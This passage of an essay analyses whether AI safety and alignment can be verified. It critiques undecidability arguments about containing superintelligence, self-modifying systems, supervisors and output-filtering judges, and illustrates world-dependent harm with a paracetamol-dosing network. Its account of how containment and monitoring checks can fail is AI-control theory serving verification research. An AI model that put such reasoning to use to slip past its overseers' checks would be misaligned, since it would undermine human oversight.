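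Fixed transformers with an appending manager can simulate these automata, so the same limit applies to them. Suppose such a system outputs a forbidden token exactly when its input is a correct record. We can decide whether any given text triggers the token, but no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a triggering text exists.

The result holds even for a single model with fixed weights, because the checker can read the description of M from the beginning of its input instead of having it built in. Suppose a developer writes that part as a prompt and a user supplies the rest. Then no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether some user message leads to the forbidden token. The question is semi-decidable, because trying all messages in order of length will eventually find such a message if one exists. It becomes decidable if messages have a maximum length.

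| Context manager | Available memory | Does this input lead to a bad output? | Does any input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Constant | Decidable | Decidable |
| Appends one token per step | Proportional to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Appends one or two tokens per step | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Reads and writes external memory | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |

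A question can be decidable even when inputs have unlimited length. A summarising system accepts such inputs but has finitely many states, so a graph search covers all of them. The question is also decidable for the fixed-width encoders that Sälzer and colleagues studied. These encoders process the input in a fixed number of layers, whereas a system with a queue can overwrite its input and reread it any number of times.

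### The objection that all memory is finite

No physical computer has unlimited memory. Once a memory limit is stated, these undecidability results no longer apply, because an algorithm can search the finitely many states.

The cost is exponential in the limit. For one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits.

The answer also applies only to the memory limit used in the check. A program that fails when a stored list reaches a billion entries will pass every check that allows fewer entries. If the operator later adds storage, the earlier result no longer covers the system.

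Suppose a program stops with an error when it runs out of memory, instead of letting numbers wrap around. Until then, it behaves exactly as it would with unlimited memory. If the unlimited version ever fails, it does so after finitely many steps and has used only finitely much memory, so every large enough computer fails in the same way. If the unlimited version never fails, no computer of any size does. The unlimited version therefore fails exactly when the program fails at some memory size, and whether that happens is a reasonable question about software that people will run on many different machines.

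That question is undecidable, although it is decidable for each fixed size. As with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can compute, for every program, a bound on the sizes that need to be checked.

An operator can avoid the problem by building a memory limit into the system. If the context manager never stores more than a fixed number of tokens, a proof for that number covers everything the system can do. Finding the proof by searching the states may still take far too much computation.

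We can also sometimes prove that a particular loop is safe with unlimited memory, even though the general problem is undecidable. In the four-line program, counter 0 is always at least 1 when line 1 runs, because line 0 has just added 1 to a number that is never negative. Line 1 therefore never jumps to STOP. This argument holds for every memory size, as long as the counter can't wrap around.

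## Claims that AI safety is undecidable, and properties that depend on the world

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend or value, though researchers define this in different ways. Several papers argue from the halting problem or Rice's theorem that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, or even safe. Neither theorem applies to a fixed network with bounded inputs, because a program can check every input. The arguments therefore need further assumptions about AI systems.

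### From halting to harm

The best-known argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, suppose that a function Harm(R, D) could tell, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms people. They then consider a program whose input is another program T, together with an input I for T:

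```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for an operation that harms people. Running T by itself harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. The function Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that perfect containment is impossible, meaning that no controller can block programs exactly when they would harm people.

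The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assumes a system that can run any program for as long as it takes, on inputs of any length. They reject methods for restricted programs because, they argue, developers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language and give it the state of the world as input. But some programs written in such a language, such as one that sorts a list, can't run every other program. Sensors also deliver only a limited number of bits per second.

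*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes two replies. The first is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. This reply isn't quite enough, because HaltHarm is a particular program, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether HaltHarm does harm.

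Developers can avoid this problem by building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A time limit would also work. If HaltHarm exits if T hasn't finished after a million steps, anyone can simulate those steps to find out whether it reaches HarmHumans().

Containment is also easier if the controller is allowed to block some harmless programs. For example, it could simulate each run for a million steps and block every run that hasn't finished harmlessly by then. This would never let a harmful run through. For HaltHarm, an even simpler controller could start the program and stop it at the call to HarmHumans(). This requires no prediction, but it works only because the harmful operation is labeled.

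Alfonseca and colleagues accept that undecidability doesn't rule out answers in particular cases. Their example is the busy beaver problem of finding how much a Turing machine with n states can do on a blank tape before it halts. No algorithm solves this for every n. When they wrote, the five-state record was 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether it could be beaten. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it can't be.

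### Self-modification and supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers AI systems that rewrite their own programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that this result doesn't extend to all possible hardware configurations, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, or to later versions of a system that rewrites itself.

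The argument about self-modification uses a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status (safe or unsafe), and then concludes that a system can have a permanent safety certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let "safe" mean that the program answers every question, a property that Gumbau Mezquita also uses. Questions and answers are whole numbers, and Φ works like this:

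- The new program first computes the old program's answer to question 0.
- If that answer is even, the new program answers each question with the old answer plus 2.
- If it is odd, the new program runs forever.

This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that starts by answering 0 to everything will later answer 2 to everything, then 4, then 6. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that it will always answer.

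If a self-modifying system has a fixed amount of memory, its program is part of its state. The graph search for loops with bounded memory therefore covers every version the system could turn itself into, though it would take an enormous amount of computation. The memory limit has to include everything the system can reach, including any other computers it can copy itself to.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor that can check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a checker can be far simpler than the thing it checks. The exhaustive loop is a few lines long whatever network it runs, and a program that checks formal proofs doesn't need to be able to find them. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but supervisors don't have to be built that way.

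### Hard to verify or impossible to verify

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) distinguishes verifying alignment for feedforward networks, which is NP-hard, from verifying it for Turing-complete systems, which is undecidable. The other arguments tend to conflate these cases. Agarwal notes that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision belong to the first group. Assuming P ≠ NP, no method of verifying them can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and always fast, though exhaustive checking is slow but achieves the first two.

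Agarwal adds a "statistical barrier", which is supposed to remain even if P = NP. A fast method can test only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might give the same outputs on all the inputs tested. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when x > θ, for x between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them.

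A single test at x = 0.05 can, though, and someone who can read θ doesn't need a test. The proof applies only to methods that run the system without looking inside it. It also assumes that no finite set of inputs can settle whether a system is aligned, which excludes bounded inputs.

Agarwal's experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU nodes, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal used interval arithmetic to prove this for up to 49% of that region. For the whole region, the method guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002, which Agarwal presents as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts. But interval arithmetic uses the network's weights and covers every input in the region, so the gap comes from loose bounds rather than missing observations. The 32 nodes divide the plane along at most 32 lines, which create at most 1 + 32 +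 496 = 529 pieces. Solving at most 529 small linear programs would therefore settle the question exactly for the real-valued model.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Agarwal and Alfonseca and colleagues, and calls such theorems general worst-case results. Despite the title, Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and the paper's claim is about guarantees in open-ended use. Großmann also cites a result that verifying simple properties of one class of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is decidable but can require exponential memory in the worst case.

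The arguments make these assumptions:

| Argument | System | Inputs | A single method must handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Can run any program | Any length | Every program and input |
| Gumbau Mezquita, on self-modification | Any program, with no memory limit | Any length | Every program |
| Agarwal, undecidability | Turing-complete transformers | Any length | Every such transformer |
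| Agarwal, statistical barrier | Any, seen only through tests | Infinitely many | Every system in the class |
| Agarwal, NP-hardness | Feedforward ReLU networks | Bounded or unbounded | Every such network |

Only the last row covers feedforward networks with bounded inputs, and its result limits how fast they can be verified, not whether they can be. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* belongs with the first three rows. It argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

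### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that nobody can verify arbitrary programs. They conclude that developers should build systems that always halt, and they mention feedforward networks with L-bit inputs as a case where checking all $2^L$ inputs decides alignment.

Some papers that claim AI safety is undecidable explain the general impossibility with a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. A feedforward network can't run the exhaustive loop on itself in this way. If the network takes $t$ steps per input, the loop needs at least $2^L \cdot t$ steps to check all $2^L$ inputs and approve the network, which is more than the $t$ steps the network has.

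Putting a network in a loop can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model may never produce the token that ends its reply, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent program can still call the model again and again. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state. Guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable only if the inputs are also bounded, so their claim that halting is enough is too strong.

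They also propose a way to get a guarantee without checking every input. A second program, the judge, tests each output as the network produces it and replaces any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. This works for every network that halts, if each input has an acceptable default, and it requires one test per output instead of $2^L$ tests in advance. Clipping a probability to the range from 0 to 1 is a simple example.

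Melo and colleagues acknowledge that, for most purposes, the hard part is writing the judge. The judge also has to be fast. Großmann cites a proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### When the table does not contain the answer

A test that uses only a network's input and output must give the same result whenever both are the same. Some requirements also depend on facts about the world that the input and output don't determine. For example, a camera can record exactly the same pixels from a pedestrian and from a life-size poster of one. "There is a person ahead" is true in the first case and false in the second, so no test based only on the image and the label can be right in both. More computing power wouldn't help, because the image doesn't contain the missing information.

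"People would say that this image shows a pedestrian" is a different requirement. If we fix whose opinion counts, each image has one answer and some finite table lists them all. The requirement is therefore computable in a trivial sense, but nobody has the table. If a second network supplied the missing answers, checking every image would only show whether the two networks agree.

Harm usually depends on facts outside the table too. Suppose a network advises adults on paracetamol (acetaminophen), with a limit of eight 500-milligram tablets in 24 hours. The user reports having taken r tablets, from 0 to 8, and the network replies with the number they may take now:

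$$N(r) = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(r - 6).$$

The network N recommends two tablets when the reported number r is six or less, one when it is seven and none when it is eight. The specification r + N(r) ≤ 8 holds for all nine inputs, so the exhaustive check passes.

However, some users have also taken cold capsules that contain 500 milligrams of paracetamol each, and didn't count them. This is what happens when a user reports six tablets:

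| Uncounted capsules | Network's reply | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | No |

The input and output are the same in every row, so we need a model of the user before we can check for overdoses by exhaustion. If we assume that users follow the advice and have taken at most two uncounted capsules, the loop has 9 × 3 = 27 cases to check, and the total exceeds eight in seven of them.

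In two of those seven, the user reported eight tablets and the network recommended none. The capsules had already put the user over the limit, so the advice didn't cause the overdose. In the other five, the network recommended a tablet and the total was too high. To test whether advice causes harm, the model also has to include what would have happened without it.

A more cautious network, ReLU(2 − ReLU(r − 4)), has no such cases. But it allows no further dose for someone who has taken six tablets and no capsules, and it still fails for a user who has taken four tablets and three capsules. If the number of uncounted capsules could be anything up to eight, the only safe reply to every user would be zero. The designer can add a question about capsules, which gives the network another input, or assume that large numbers of capsules don't occur. Checking every input to the network can't confirm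 that assumption. The model also leaves out the time between doses, liver disease and users who ignore the advice.

In general, the specification needs a set E of possible environments and a program W that computes the outcome W(e, x, y) when the network gives output y to input x in environment e. An output passes if the outcome is acceptable in every environment compatible with x. If E is finite, the loop needs at most |D| × |E| tests. If the output affects later inputs, W has to model the whole sequence of events, as the collision analysis of ACAS Xu did for two aircraft.

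Some of the facts that determine whether an output is safe may not exist yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The help is harmless today, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Großmann also cites work in which individually safe answers combine to reveal harmful information, which testing each answer separately would miss.

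In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues made the need for such a model explicit in a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes that Rice's theorem settles such questions in general, and treats stating human wishes precisely enough for a machine as a separate problem. This problem doesn't arise in the HaltHarm argument because one operation is labelled as harmful.

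### What "in principle" is worth

Even with a perfect specification, most exhaustive checks will never finish. Scott Aaronson discusses a similar gap between what is possible in principle and what is feasible in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If conversations have a maximum length, a finite table could list a good reply at every point in every possible conversation. A program that used this table could pass Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. So computability theory can't show that machines are unable to pass. But the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, and the interesting question is whether a program of reasonable size and speed can do the same job. Aaronson writes that the results of Gödel and Turing may look like a warm-up to people who work on complexity.

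The same criticism applies to verification by exhaustion. An engineer who knows that a check would end after $10^{4983}$ years still doesn't know whether the network is safe. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting systems to about $2^{80}$ states instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Checking $2^{80}$ states would take 38 million years at a billion evaluations a second, or two weeks at $10^{18}$ a second.

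Decidability still affects what people can prove. If a network meets its specification on a finite set of inputs, a proof always exists, because the record of checking every input is one. Programs in general have no such guarantee. Suppose every program that never fails had a proof of this from some fixed list of true axioms. We could then search for a proof while also running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer to find a failure. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so we could always decide whether a program ever fails, which is undecidable. So whichever true axioms we choose, some programs never fail but can't be proved from them never to fail.

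So the remaining unknown for a network is the length of the shortest proof. It can be much shorter than the exhaustive record, as with the card-number checksum. If NP and coNP differ, some networks probably have no short proof, but developers don't have to deploy those networks. They can choose a design because it is easy to verify, as CSER recommends, or filter the output of a network that is hard to verify. Melo and colleagues want to start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They leave applying this to language models for future work.
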